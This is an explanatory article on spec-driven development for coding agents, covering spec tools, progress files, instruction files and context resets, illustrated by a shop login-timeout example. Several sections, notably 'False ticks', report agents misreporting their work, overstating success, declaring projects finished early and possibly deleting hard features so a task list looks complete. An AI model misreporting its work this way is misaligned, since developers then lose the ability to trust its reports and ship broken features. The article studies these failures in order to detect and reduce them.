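An agent has to guess whatever the developer has not decided or mentioned. Spec-driven development is meant to settle these points first. The developer and the agent write a specification (or spec), which states what the software must do and how to check that it does. They usually add a plan and a task list, and the developer reviews these documents before the agent writes any code.

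For about fifty years, software engineers have recommended writing a specification before the code, but specs took so much effort that most projects did without them. An agent can draft one in minutes and work from ordinary English. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, counted 470,795 spec files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, and 92% of the files first appeared in 2026. One app generator produced 13,749 of those repositories, and others hold homework or one-off experiments, so the count is better evidence of wide interest than of sustained use.

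### From intent to checked code

GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit that follows the usual stages. The developer first writes a short account of what to build and why, without technical details. The agent expands it into a specification, which the developer reads and corrects. The developer then sets a technical direction, such as which database to use, and the agent writes a plan that follows it. From the specification and the plan, the agent makes a list of tasks and works through it. The list can also serve as a record of progress. At the end, the agent or a test suite compares the code with the specification.

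The agent therefore writes almost every document as well as the code. Nearly all of the 21 practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed worked this way. People wrote specs themselves mainly for their most uncertain work.

The interviewees differed more in how they handled approval. Seven approved each stage of every change, although some only skimmed the documents. Ten approved the spec and then let agents build it with little supervision, relying on tests and review agents. Another three specified the whole system before writing any code, which sometimes took months.

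### A login session that expires after 30 minutes

Suppose the shop owner from the earlier example worries about staff who walk away from a logged-in computer. A developer tells the agent to "log people out after a while". The agent could choose a time limit, write the code and report success, but it would have guessed at several things the owner cares about.

The owner easily chooses a limit of 30 minutes, but the agent also needs instructions on whether to count from the login or from the user's last action. If it counts from the login, the system will log out someone who is busy entering an order. If it counts from the last action, somebody must decide what qualifies as an action. The shop's order page asks the server for new orders every minute, even when nobody is at the desk. If those automatic requests count as actions, a session on that page will never expire, and the limit won't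 resolve the owner's worry.

A spec can record the answers in a few lines. Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* uses a sentence pattern called EARS, in which each requirement names an event and the system's response:

- WHEN 30 minutes have passed since the user's last click or key press, THE SYSTEM SHALL end the session.
- WHEN a page requests data automatically, THE SYSTEM SHALL leave the time of the last action unchanged.
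- WHEN a user acts in an ended session, THE SYSTEM SHALL refuse the action and show the login page.

The developer adds that sessions in the shop's mobile app must not change. Acceptance tests then turn the requirements into cases with definite answers. In each case, the user logs in at 9:00.

| What happens next | Required result |
|---|---|
| Clicks at 9:20 and again at 9:49:59 | The second click works |
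| Clicks at 9:20 and again at 9:50:00 | The login page appears |
| Leaves the order page open and clicks at 9:31 | The login page appears |
| Uses the mobile app and next taps it at 9:45 | The app still works |

The first case fails if the agent counts the time from login. The second fails if it sets the limit to 60 minutes, and the third fails if automatic requests keep the session alive. A looser test, such as leaving the computer for two hours and expecting the login page, would still pass with a 60-minute limit. The tests can run on a simulated clock, so nobody has to wait for the session to expire.

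The plan covers how to build all this, for example by storing the time of the last action in the server's session record and marking automatic requests so that the server can recognise them. These choices are kept out of the spec, usually because they can change without changing what the owner asked for.

### Spec Kit, Kiro and OpenSpec

Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec all use ordinary text files in the project folder. They differ in how often the developer must approve something and in what happens to the spec afterwards. The table draws on the makers' documents and the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, who also measured the length of specs in public projects.

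| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with | About 30 agents | Kiro's own products | About 30 agents |
| Main files | Spec, plan, tasks | Requirements, design, tasks | Proposal, specs, design, tasks |
| Approval | The user starts each step | Between phases, unless the user skips it | None required |
| Check after coding | Compares code with spec, plan and tasks | Optional tests based on the requirements | Optional check of each change |
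| Spec after the change | The team decides | Kiro updates one spec per feature | OpenSpec updates a lasting spec and archives the change |
| Median spec length | 1,286 words | 877 words | 527 words (lasting), 334 (open change) |

Spec Kit has the most checks before coding. One command checks the requirements for ambiguity, another tests their quality against a checklist, and a third checks for contradictions between the spec, plan and tasks. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* recommends all three for production features or unclear work. If checklist items are still open, the command that starts the coding asks the user whether to proceed. After coding, another command compares the result with the documents and adds a task for each gap. The user repeats the coding and the comparison until no gaps are found.

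Kiro has a separate type of spec for bugs, which lists the current behaviour, the expected behaviour and the behaviour that must not change. In the monthly export example, the weekly report would be listed as behaviour that must not change. For a well-understood feature, the user can have Kiro write all three files without stopping for approval. Kiro's editor can also turn requirements into property-based tests, which check that a general rule holds for many generated inputs. For the login session, such a test could generate random sequences of clicks and pauses and check that no click succeeds after a 30-minute gap.

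In OpenSpec, one command writes all four documents for a change, a second carries out the tasks, and a third archives the change and updates the lasting spec. Users can edit any document at any time. Fission-AI's *OpenSpec* page calls Spec Kit heavyweight and objects that Kiro ties users to its own editor. These criticisms come from a competitor, but the median lengths are consistent with the one about Spec Kit.

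### What practitioners report

Until 2026, most accounts of the benefits came from people who made or promoted these tools. Agarwal and colleagues compared what the toolmakers prescribe with what people do. They interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2026, including eight who had released tools. They also analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, and 36,890 spec files from 266 repositories, each with at least ten stars and ten changes to its specs. OpenSpec produced 78% of the files, so the repository results mostly describe its users.

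In the interviews, all eight toolmakers and ten of the 13 users reported that specs made agents work more reliably. The users described less debugging and rework, and said that agents could complete larger tasks with less supervision. One of the other three users found direct prompting much better than detailed plans.

The interviewees could not separate this benefit from the improvement in the models over the same months, and one credited the models with most of the benefit. People who volunteer to talk about a method also tend to have kept using it. The 18 accounts are good evidence that experienced users value specs, but they can't show how much of the benefit came from specs.

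The Reddit posts were more sceptical. One team that had used spec-driven development for months compared it with direct prompting. The runs with specs typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and the team could not prove that the code was any better. This is a single team's post about its own work, and the code may have improved in ways the team could not prove. But it is a rare attempt to measure both the extra tokens and time that specs require and their effect on the code.

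Fourteen interviewees raised the cost of tokens, and one complained that planning used 80% of them. Seven said that specs saved them tokens or rework later. Ten complained about time. Seven, overlapping with these groups, described faster delivery, although participants credited that speed to AI in general.

To limit the work involved, most people write specs for large or risky features and skip them for small fixes, experiments and emergency repairs. In the repositories, an estimated 82% of specs describe new features. A few organisations also gained a shared record that people outside the development team could read. One interviewee's product owner said it was now possible to see what the developers were doing.

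### Specifications that a program can run

A controlled comparison is easier when a program both writes the spec and enforces it. *CODESPEC* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system and tests it on adding features to existing software. The tasks come from FeatureBench, where the instructions average 4,800 words and a solution takes about 800 lines of code.

CodeSpec first has the model split a request into smaller requirements. For each one, the model traces a path through the code, from where the feature starts to the behaviour a user would see. It must support each link in the path with evidence from both the request and the existing code. For the login session, a path might run from a click to the function that records it, then to the session record, the function that checks the time, and the login page.

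The model then turns each path into two sets of checks. One set tests whether the necessary pieces exist, connect and pass the right data. The other tests outputs, boundary cases and state changes, such as a session going from active to ended. After each edit, the agent is told which checks failed, and it keeps working until every check passes or it reaches its step limit.

Wang and colleagues compared CodeSpec with four other agents, all running DeepSeek V4 Pro. RTADev also plans the architecture first, but its plan is ordinary text. Each cell gives the average share of the required tests that passed, followed by the number of tasks the agent solved completely.

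| | Lite (30 tasks) | Fast (100 tasks) | Full (200 tasks) | Cost per task (Full) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenHands | 60.0% / 6 | 41.4% / 10 | 37.1% / 18 | $0.11 |
| Claude Code | 59.8% / 6 | 47.0% / 14 | 41.1% / 23 | $0.10 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 62.6% / 7 | 49.6% / 24 | 43.4% / 25 | $0.09 |
| RTADev | 65.3% / 6 | 49.7% / 15 | 46.1% / 26 | $0.15 |
| CodeSpec | 70.7% / 9 | 55.0% / 17 | 49.9% / 28 | $0.16 |

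CodeSpec passed the largest share of tests on all three sets. According to the paper's text, it also solved the most tasks on every set, but on the Fast set Mini-SWE-Agent solved 24 and CodeSpec solved 17. The 24 may be a misprint, since Mini-SWE-Agent solved only 25 tasks on the Full set. CodeSpec was also the most expensive agent on every set. With GPT-5.4 mini on the Lite tasks, it passed 54.7% of tests at $1.30 per task, the same cost as RTADev, while Codex passed 51.7% at $0.70.

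Its lead over RTADev was 5.4 points on the Lite set and 3.8 on the Full set. The standard deviations are about five and three points, so a different selection of tasks could shrink or remove that lead. It led the ordinary agents by more. Removing both sets of checks lowered the Lite score from 70.7% to 62.6% and halved the cost to $0.09.

CodeSpec also led on 104 tasks that started from an empty folder, passing 46.6% of tests compared with 41.6% for Claude Code. It solved eight of the tasks completely, one more than RTADev. Its lead over the best rival was eight points on the smallest programs and about one point on those with more than 4,000 lines.

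No person reads or approves anything in CodeSpec, so its results support giving an agent a design that a program can check, but do not show whether a document that a developer reviews would work as well.

### Departures, unread pages and early mistakes

Agents don't always follow the spec. Eight of the 21 interviewees described agents departing from it during implementation, and agents in the StaminaBench runs also broke rules in the original description. If the spec sets a 30-minute session limit and the agent writes 60, a developer who checks only that sessions expire will miss the error.

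Some tools use a model to compare the code with the spec, but one toolmaker told Agarwal and colleagues that such a check worked only about half the time. An ambiguous requirement makes the comparison harder, since several versions of the code can seem to satisfy it. Acceptance tests are a stronger check on the behaviour they cover. The second test in the session example, for instance, would catch the 60-minute limit.

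Wang and colleagues gave the agent the same CodeSpec design either as text or as checks. The results were similar on short tasks. With instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, the agent passed 71.8% of tests with the checks and 43.8% with the text. The comparison used 30 tasks in total, so each group is small and the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result agrees with the earlier evidence that text in a long context can lose its influence on an agent.

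People also skim or skip long specs. Seven interviewees read specs in full, seven read parts or skimmed, and five mainly left the review to other agents. In the public repositories, 98.3% of spec files had a single recorded author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specs. Teams may discuss specs elsewhere, but if nobody reads a spec, the agent's guesses in it look like approved decisions.

Partial reading is less of a problem if people read the right parts. Agarwal and colleagues suggest putting the problem, key decisions and acceptance criteria first, and treating the rest as background for the agent. The shop's owner could check the four session tests in a minute without reading the plan.

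Writing details early can also spread a mistake. If the agent wrongly decides that automatic requests count as actions, it may put that decision in the spec, build it into the code and write tests that confirm it. The spec, code and tests will then match, but all three will contain the mistake. Some interviewees therefore refused to let an agent review its own implementation. A second agent may catch slips, but it can't know what the owner wants unless somebody has told it.

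Of the 21 interviewees, 11 had people set the acceptance criteria, define the tests or review them. Two of those 11 described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. The sample is small, the interviewees had different jobs, and nobody measured defects, but the difference fits the idea that a person's time is better spent deciding what counts as correct than reading every line of code.

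Delaying decisions about the code also limits the damage. Users of OpenSpec and Spec Kit are told to keep implementation detail out of the spec, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of the specs in their sample contain some. Users often added it where they expected the agent to do badly, or where it could not infer something, such as how to call a company's internal systems. When developers had only a vague idea of what they wanted, some built a prototype first and wrote the spec afterwards.

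### Specs and instruction files that go out of date

An approved spec can become wrong when the code changes and nobody updates the spec, a problem called spec decay. Suppose the owner decides that 30 minutes is too short, and a developer changes the code to 60 without touching the spec. Seven interviewees reported spec decay. Emergency repairs are one cause, because they change behaviour when nobody has time to update the spec.

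Specs probably go out of date faster when they contain implementation detail. Of the specs that contained such detail, 75% named things like classes, functions, file paths or library versions. A developer can rename a function without changing anything for users, but a spec that uses the old name is then out of date.

The repositories can't show how common spec decay is. Although 81.5% of spec files had only one recorded change, many were archives that nobody was meant to update, and the count missed any edits made before a file was moved. Among OpenSpec's lasting specs, 47% had only one. Some teams avoid the problem by discarding specs once the code exists and keeping only the acceptance tests or a short design record.

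Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md give better evidence of what stale documents do, because researchers have tested agents with them. Even an up-to-date file does not clearly help. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four 2025 models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder) on 300 tasks from well-known projects. They added 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written instruction files.

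Files the agents generated lowered success by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, and raised cost by 20% and 23%. Files written by the developers raised success by 2.4% and cost by up to 19%. None of these changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

The agents were following the files. They used uv, a package tool, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, and they also ran more tests and searched more. But overviews of the project did not help them find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise including only instructions that an agent could not get from the project, such as unusual conventions. An earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, which covered 124 code changes, found shorter run times with an AGENTS.md file, so the effect on cost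 may depend on the project and the agent.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examined three outdated lines from real projects. Agents attempted 22 small repair tasks with each line left stale, corrected or deleted, for 732 runs in total. One line gave a test command for a folder that had since moved, and agents used the wrong location in 78 of 80 runs with that line. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the stale command added roughly two tool calls per run, an increase of about a third over the corrected version.

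The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so counting successes would have shown no harm. But in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The shell often reported success anyway because of how the agent had written the command. No agent corrected the file in any of the three cases. At two extra calls per session, 50 sessions would waste about 100 calls that a one-line edit could have prevented.

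Conflicts over how to write code did more damage. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code followed another. For instance, the file required `print` for messages while the code used a logging system. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

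The agents followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The harness presents the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a file or web page can't take control of the agent. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when the documentation disagreed and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every run passed its tests.

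That sentence suits coding conventions, and in the experiment the file was always the outdated side. With a spec for behaviour, either the spec or the code can be wrong. If the spec gives a limit of 30 minutes and the code gives 60, the owner may have changed the limit, or an agent may have got it wrong. No fixed rule handles both cases, because always following the code would preserve the agent's mistake and always following the spec would undo the owner's decision. An automatic check can find the disagreement, but somebody who knows what the owner wants has to resolve it.

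The 90.1% figure may not apply to specs. An agent often opens a spec with the same tool it uses to read code, so the model might not give the spec priority over the code. Xu and Wu did not test this.

### The document and the thinking behind it

Writing a spec can also help developers work out what they want. The shop's owner may not have considered automatic requests before reading the agent's draft. Several interviewees told Agarwal and colleagues that drafting a spec clarified their aims, or that reading the agent's version revealed decisions they had not made. The reported benefit might therefore come mostly from this thinking, with the document itself adding little.

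If so, a short planning conversation followed by a good prompt should work about as well. Many agents already have a plan mode for this, and using it would avoid the work of writing and maintaining several files. The team on Reddit that paid more for no provable gain might have been just as clear about its aims when it prompted directly.

Agents did far better on the freelance jobs in SWE-Clar when given complete requirements than when given the original requests. The simulated client knew the answers all along, so the gain came from passing information to the agent, not from anyone clarifying their own thoughts. But a detailed prompt could have included the same information, so the result does not show that a separate spec is necessary.

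Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment with three conditions. In the first, a developer writes a spec and gives it to the agent. In the second, the developer writes a spec but the agent never sees it, so the developer prompts it in the usual way. In the third, there is no spec. The tasks stay the same, and the researchers repeat the test with different models.

The difference in results between withholding a written spec from the agent and having no spec would measure what the developer gained from writing. The difference between giving the agent the spec and withholding it would measure what the agent gained from the document. In a hypothetical example, if agents solved 40% of tasks without a spec, 55% with a withheld one and 60% with the spec in hand, clearer thinking would account for 15 of the 20 points. Researchers would have to assign the conditions at random, and a developer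 could not do the same task twice, because writing the first spec would influence every later attempt.

Task length would matter too. A clear prompt may be enough for a job that fits in one session. On a longer job, the agent starts each new session without that prompt but can still read a spec in the project folder. An experiment limited to short tasks could therefore miss one of the main reasons for writing a spec.

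## Keeping tasks and progress in files

A specification describes what the software must do, but not how much of it has been built. During a long job, much of that information is only in the agent's context. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that half-finished plans and working theories disappear when the context resets unless the agent has written them down, and that they become less useful once they are out of date.

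A file on disk outlasts the session, but it helps only if one agent writes down what the next one needs and the next one reads it. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) describes training tasks that force agents to do both. When its context is nearly full, the agent must write a short continuation file. The harness then replaces the context with one that contains only the file's location.

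### Anthropic's two-agent harness

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known design of this kind. Anthropic compares a long project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to build a production-quality program when given only a short request, such as to build a clone of claude.ai, even when the harness kept running it in new contexts.

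The agent tended to attempt the whole program at once and run out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what the half-written code was for. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that several features worked and declare the job finished.

Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different job. Its prompt asks the agent to prepare the project for later sessions by creating:

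- a script, `init.sh`, that starts the program for testing;
- a feature list in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily;
- a progress log, `claude-progress.txt`;
- an initial commit, which is a saved snapshot of the project in the version-control program Git.

For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 features, each with the steps of a test and all marked as failing. Every later session gets a second prompt, which makes the agent work through the same routine:

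1. It checks which folder it is in and reads the progress log and the recent commits.
2. It reads the feature list and picks the most important unfinished feature.
3. It starts the program and tests the basics. For the claude.ai clone, it opened a new chat, sent a message and checked for a reply. If an earlier session left something broken, the agent repairs that first.
4. It builds the one feature and tests it in a browser, as a user would.
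5. It marks the feature as passing, commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the log.

Anthropic describes these as two agents, but only their opening prompts differ. The tools and the rest of the harness are the same. Each part of the design addresses a failure that Anthropic had seen.

| Failure | What the harness does about it |
|---|---|
| The agent attempts everything at once | The list divides the work, and the prompt allows one feature per session |
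| A later agent declares the project finished too early | Every feature starts as failing, so unfinished ones stay visible |
| A session leaves bugs or unexplained code | The log and commits record the work, and the next session tests the program before adding to it |
| The agent marks a feature as done without testing it properly | Each entry lists test steps, and the prompt requires careful testing first |
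| Each session works out again how to run the program | The script starts it |

Even with the files, Claude often ran some tests on the code but missed that a feature didn't work for a user. Anthropic reports a dramatic improvement after it gave Claude a tool for controlling a browser. The tool could not show Claude the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that used these alerts tended to have more bugs.

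An agent could also make the list look complete by deleting difficult features. The prompt therefore allows it to change only the pass mark and describes removing or editing tests as unacceptable. Anthropic chose JSON for the list because the model was less likely to overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, a format for ordinary documents. But two of its staff, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), point out in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the format does not prevent destructive edits.

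How much the files helped is unknown. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) notes that Anthropic did not report completion rates, bug counts, costs or a comparison with a simpler set-up. The results come from one company using its own model, mostly on web applications.

The closest experiment comes from *InfiAgent* (2026), which describes a general-purpose agent that keeps its working state in files. When the researchers replaced the files with long, compressed prompts, the agent covered much less of its task and its results varied more between runs, even with models that had large context windows. The result supports keeping state in files, but the experiment didn't test Anthropic's feature list or its rule of one feature per session.

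Giving an agent one feature at a time may already matter less. Prabaker and Wilson report that Claude Opus 4.6 built coherently for two hours without this restriction. Their team dropped it from a later harness but kept the shared files.

### A task entry and a progress note

In the shop example, automatic requests from the order page must not keep a login session alive past its 30-minute limit. An entry for this requirement in the task list could look like this:

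```json
{
  "task": "Automatic requests from the order page do not extend a session",
  "steps": [
    "Set the test clock to 9:00 and log in",
    "Leave the order page open until 9:31 without touching it",
    "Click on an order",
    "Check that the login page appears"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

The steps come from the acceptance tests in the specification. In *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, Osmani similarly recommends converting a written specification into a JSON list of small tasks with acceptance criteria when a script repeatedly restarts the agent.

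Suppose an agent completes the task and leaves this note in the progress log:

- Requests that the order page sends by itself now carry a marker. The server ignores marked requests when it records the last action.
- I first tried to recognise these requests by their address. The page's Refresh button uses the same address, so real clicks stopped counting.
- The 9:31 test passes, and so do the two tests with a click at 9:20. I did not run the mobile app test because the phone simulator would not start.
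- The stock page also refreshes itself and still keeps sessions alive. No task covers this.

A bad note would be "Fixed automatic requests. Session expiry is done and tests pass." The next agent could reasonably conclude that the mobile app test had passed. It wouldn't learn about the stock page problem, so if someone later reported it, the agent might try to recognise the requests by address, repeating a repair that had failed in a session it could not remember.

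The commit history can fill only some of these gaps. It shows exactly how the saved code changed, and an agent can use it to restore a version that worked. But if the agent gave up on the address method before committing anything, the history has no record of that attempt.

Prabaker and Wilson recommend keeping a dated log of what the agent tried, which bugs turned up, what it changed and whether the change worked, along with a short description of the project and its files. They say this has been enough for their team to resume work. The experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests that a labelled record of a failed attempt does not necessarily make the next attempt worse.

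### Execution plans at OpenAI

An OpenAI team developed a similar system for a product in which Codex wrote every line of code. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that after five months the project had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged changes.

Agents on this project use short, temporary plans for small changes. For complex work, they keep an execution plan with a progress log and a decision log, and commit it alongside the code. Active and completed plans have separate folders, and another file lists known shortcuts to fix later.

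The decision log records the reasons for decisions, which a list of passing and failing features leaves out. An agent working on the shop's order page might find the marker on automatic requests, see no use for it and remove it. The log would record that the marker stops an unattended computer from staying logged in. Lopopolo argues that a decision made in a chat thread effectively doesn't exist for the agent until somebody puts it in the project.

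The team estimates that the product took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. This estimate doesn't show how much the execution plans contributed, because the team built nothing comparable without them and also relied on strict automatic checks and agent reviewers.

### To-do lists within one session

Many agents also write a to-do list for the current session. It may look just like a task file, but it repeats information that is still in the context, whereas a task file gives an agent information it would otherwise lack. Each time the agent rewrites the list, the remaining work appears again near the end of the context, so it is no longer separated from the next step by thousands of tokens of logs.

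In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of plans and reminders in 21,120 runs of the open-source harness SWE-agent, using GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan had four stages: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix the bug and check the fix. The researchers removed the plan, changed it, or inserted it again every five steps as a reminder.

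On SWE-bench Verified, all four models solved fewer tasks without the plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly followed the same stages anyway, and large for DeepSeek-R1. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four. Only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely as a result, so the reminders may have helped the others in some other way. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reminders kept agents from doing irrelevant work. Reminders at every step may be too frequent, since one agent reportedly began to loop on such a reminder.

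An incomplete plan could be worse than none. When the researchers deleted only the instruction to reproduce the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced it less often than they did with no plan. The models seem to have treated the missing stage as unnecessary. DeepSeek-R1 did especially badly with shortened plans, but it also produced hundreds of malformed tool calls, so its results are weaker evidence about planning.

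Extra stages did not reliably help either. When the plan told agents to run the project's existing tests before anything else, DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer tasks. Liu and colleagues think the long test output drew it towards problems with the test set-up.

These results apply only indirectly to to-do lists. The plan was the same for every bug, the harness repeated it word for word, and the models were older or smaller than today's best. An agent that rewrites its own list can drop an item or change its meaning, and later copies will repeat the mistake.

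### False ticks

A feature list prevents an agent from finishing early only if the features marked as passing actually work. In Anthropic's harness, each session picks a feature still marked as failing, so later sessions won't pick a broken feature that is marked as passing. If 5% of the features in a list of 200 are wrongly marked as passing, ten broken features will be skipped. A later session's basic test may catch one of them, but otherwise a user will probably find them.

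The closest available evidence on the accuracy of agents' pass marks comes from their reports to developers. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions and found that 37.2% contained at least one claim that went beyond or contradicted the agent's own record of the work. A report can contain many claims, so this is not the error rate for a single pass mark.

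The researchers also classified 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every database command because each block began with a comment, and the user saw the same errors after restarting the server.

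Agents' admissions of failure appear to be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) examined final reports by agents whose job was to build or improve other agents. The records contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. A developer with little time should therefore check the entries marked as passing before those marked as failing.

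False reports also make up a growing share of developers' complaints, even though the overall rate of complaints has fallen. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work, and 22.6% involved a misreported status. Some agents also ignored requests to reuse an existing to-do list, or to mark a task as done only after the developer approved it. Tang and colleagues drew partly on the same collection of sessions as Yang and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

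A second model can catch many false reports if it can read what the first agent did. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the session record behind it and a guide to common kinds of false claim. It scored 93% at separating faithful from unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than when they simply asked it to find false claims. This check needs the full session record, so a harness that clears the context has to save it elsewhere.

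### Outdated notes

An agent's notes can go out of date within an hour. If the log still lists a test as failing after another session has fixed the code, a new agent may start repairing a bug that no longer exists.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, measured how often such records refer to code that later changes. Their system automatically stores each completed piece of work, such as an edit or a test result, together with the files it concerns. Of 9,226 stored records, 57.0% referred to at least one file that changed later in the same run. A record may still be true after a file changes, but the agent should check it before relying on it.

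The researchers then compared several ways of managing history in Codex, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model. They ran the comparison on SWE-EVO, which has 46 usable tasks based on software releases, and DeepSWE, which has 113 long tasks from many projects.

| What the agent had | SWE-EVO tasks solved | DeepSWE tasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Codex's usual context management | 47.8% | 35.4% |
| Older tool output hidden, no stored records | 65.2% | 34.5% |
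| Stored records with plain search | 65.2% | 32.1% |
| Stored records with links and validity checks | 69.6% | 56.6% |

Searching stored records with plain search did no better than hiding old output, so the gain on SWE-EVO may have come from a less cluttered context. On DeepSWE, the first three results are within four tasks of one another, and the large gain came only when the system linked each record to later corrections and checked it against the current code before returning it to the agent.

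The checks lengthened the average SWE-EVO task from 30 minutes to 82, and the average DeepSWE task from 42 to 54. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, a company that develops memory systems for AI.

Anthropic's harness uses a simpler safeguard: in each session, the agent tests the running program before relying on the log. This test won't reveal a bad decision in the feature list. Prabaker and Wilson say that the original first agent could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out its mistaken design choices. The rule against editing the list protects bad entries as well as good ones. In the shop example, the rule would also stop an agent from adding a task for the stock page, so a developer would have to read the log and add one.

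### Logs that grow too long

A progress log can eventually fill the context it was meant to free up. If each of 200 sessions adds a 400-token note, the file reaches 80,000 tokens, and every new agent that reads all of it starts with a crowded context. In Anthropic's sample session, the agent reads the whole progress file but only the 20 most recent commit messages.

OpenAI's team had this problem with its instructions. Lopopolo writes that one large AGENTS.md file crowded out the task and became "a graveyard of stale rules". The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. Automated checks test whether those documents are up to date and properly linked, and an agent regularly proposes corrections to text that no longer matches the code.

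A log can be very long if the agent searches it instead of loading all of it. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes an agent that played 25 games with a log of its earlier turns. The log grew to as many as 320,000 lines, but the agent used search commands and short programs to read only a small part of it each turn. The log helped most in games that required longer chains of reasoning. Searching works less well when the agent doesn't know there is something to look for, as with the stock page. Open problems therefore belong in a short summary that the agent reads in every session.

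Commit histories can also become hard to use. *SWE-Adept* (2026) tested agents that used ordinary Git commands to save and restore versions of the code during a repair. They solved more tasks than the standard SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite but fewer on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Over long runs, they made mistakes with the commands and lost track of the saved versions as they accumulated. The paper's own system did better with simpler commands and an index that linked each saved version to the step that produced it.

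## Starting each task with a clean context

Once the task list and progress log are in files, the harness can end the session after each task and start the next task with an almost empty context. This reset removes failed attempts, test output from code that has since changed, and abandoned plans. It also removes anything the agent never wrote down, such as why it chose a design or which explanations for a bug it had ruled out.

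### Four ways to begin the next task

Suppose an agent has spent 100 steps, some of them on an approach that failed, stopping the shop's order page from keeping login sessions alive. The developer next wants the same problem fixed on the stock page.

If the session continues, the harness adds the new request to the end of the context. The context still contains the agent's reasons for deciding to mark automatic requests and every version of the code the agent has read, including those it has replaced.

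Compaction replaces the earlier steps in a session, often all but the last few, with a summary, and the session continues. The model has to write the summary before it knows what the stock page will require. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each later compaction works from the output of an earlier one, so it can only lose more information.

Before a reset with a handover file, the agent commits its code, updates the task list and writes a progress note. The harness then closes the session and starts a new one with a prompt that points to those files. The new agent reads them, opens the code it needs and starts work.

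The main agent could instead describe the task to a subagent, which edits the code, runs the tests and sends back a short report. The main agent keeps its own history, which grows only by the description and the report. But if the description leaves out an approach that has already failed, the subagent may try it again. *CliffCompaction* (2026) adds that agents may need special prompting or training to know when to start a subagent.

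The end of a task is a convenient time to clear the context, because the agent needs less of the history once the code has passed its tests and been committed. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a harness that compacts only near the context limit leaves the agent working with stale text for many steps, while one that compacts at fixed intervals may interrupt unfinished work.

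Shorter sessions also reduce how much text the harness sends. The 100-step session in the earlier example, at 2,000 tokens per step, sent about ten million tokens in total. Four sessions of 25 steps would send 2.6 million. If each of the four agents also starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and notes, and spends five extra steps exploring the code, the total rises to about 4.3 million, still less than half that of the single long session. The difference in price is smaller, because the server has cached most of the text a long session resends.

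### What a fresh agent receives

For the stock page, the opening prompt could be as short as this:

> Read the session-expiry spec and the progress log. Do one task: automatic requests from the stock page must not extend a session. Run the session tests before you edit anything. When you finish, run them again with the mobile app test, commit the code and add a note to the log.

The harness adds the tool list and the project's standing instructions. The spec gives the agent the 30-minute limit, the definition of a user action and the rule that the mobile app must not change. The agent learns from the log that the order page marks its automatic requests, that an attempt to recognise them by address failed, and that nobody has run the mobile app test. It can then read the order page's code to see how the marker works.

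The new agent doesn't receive the test output from the address method, the replaced versions of the code or the first agent's reasoning. If the first agent considered a third method and rejected it without writing a note, the new agent can't know that.

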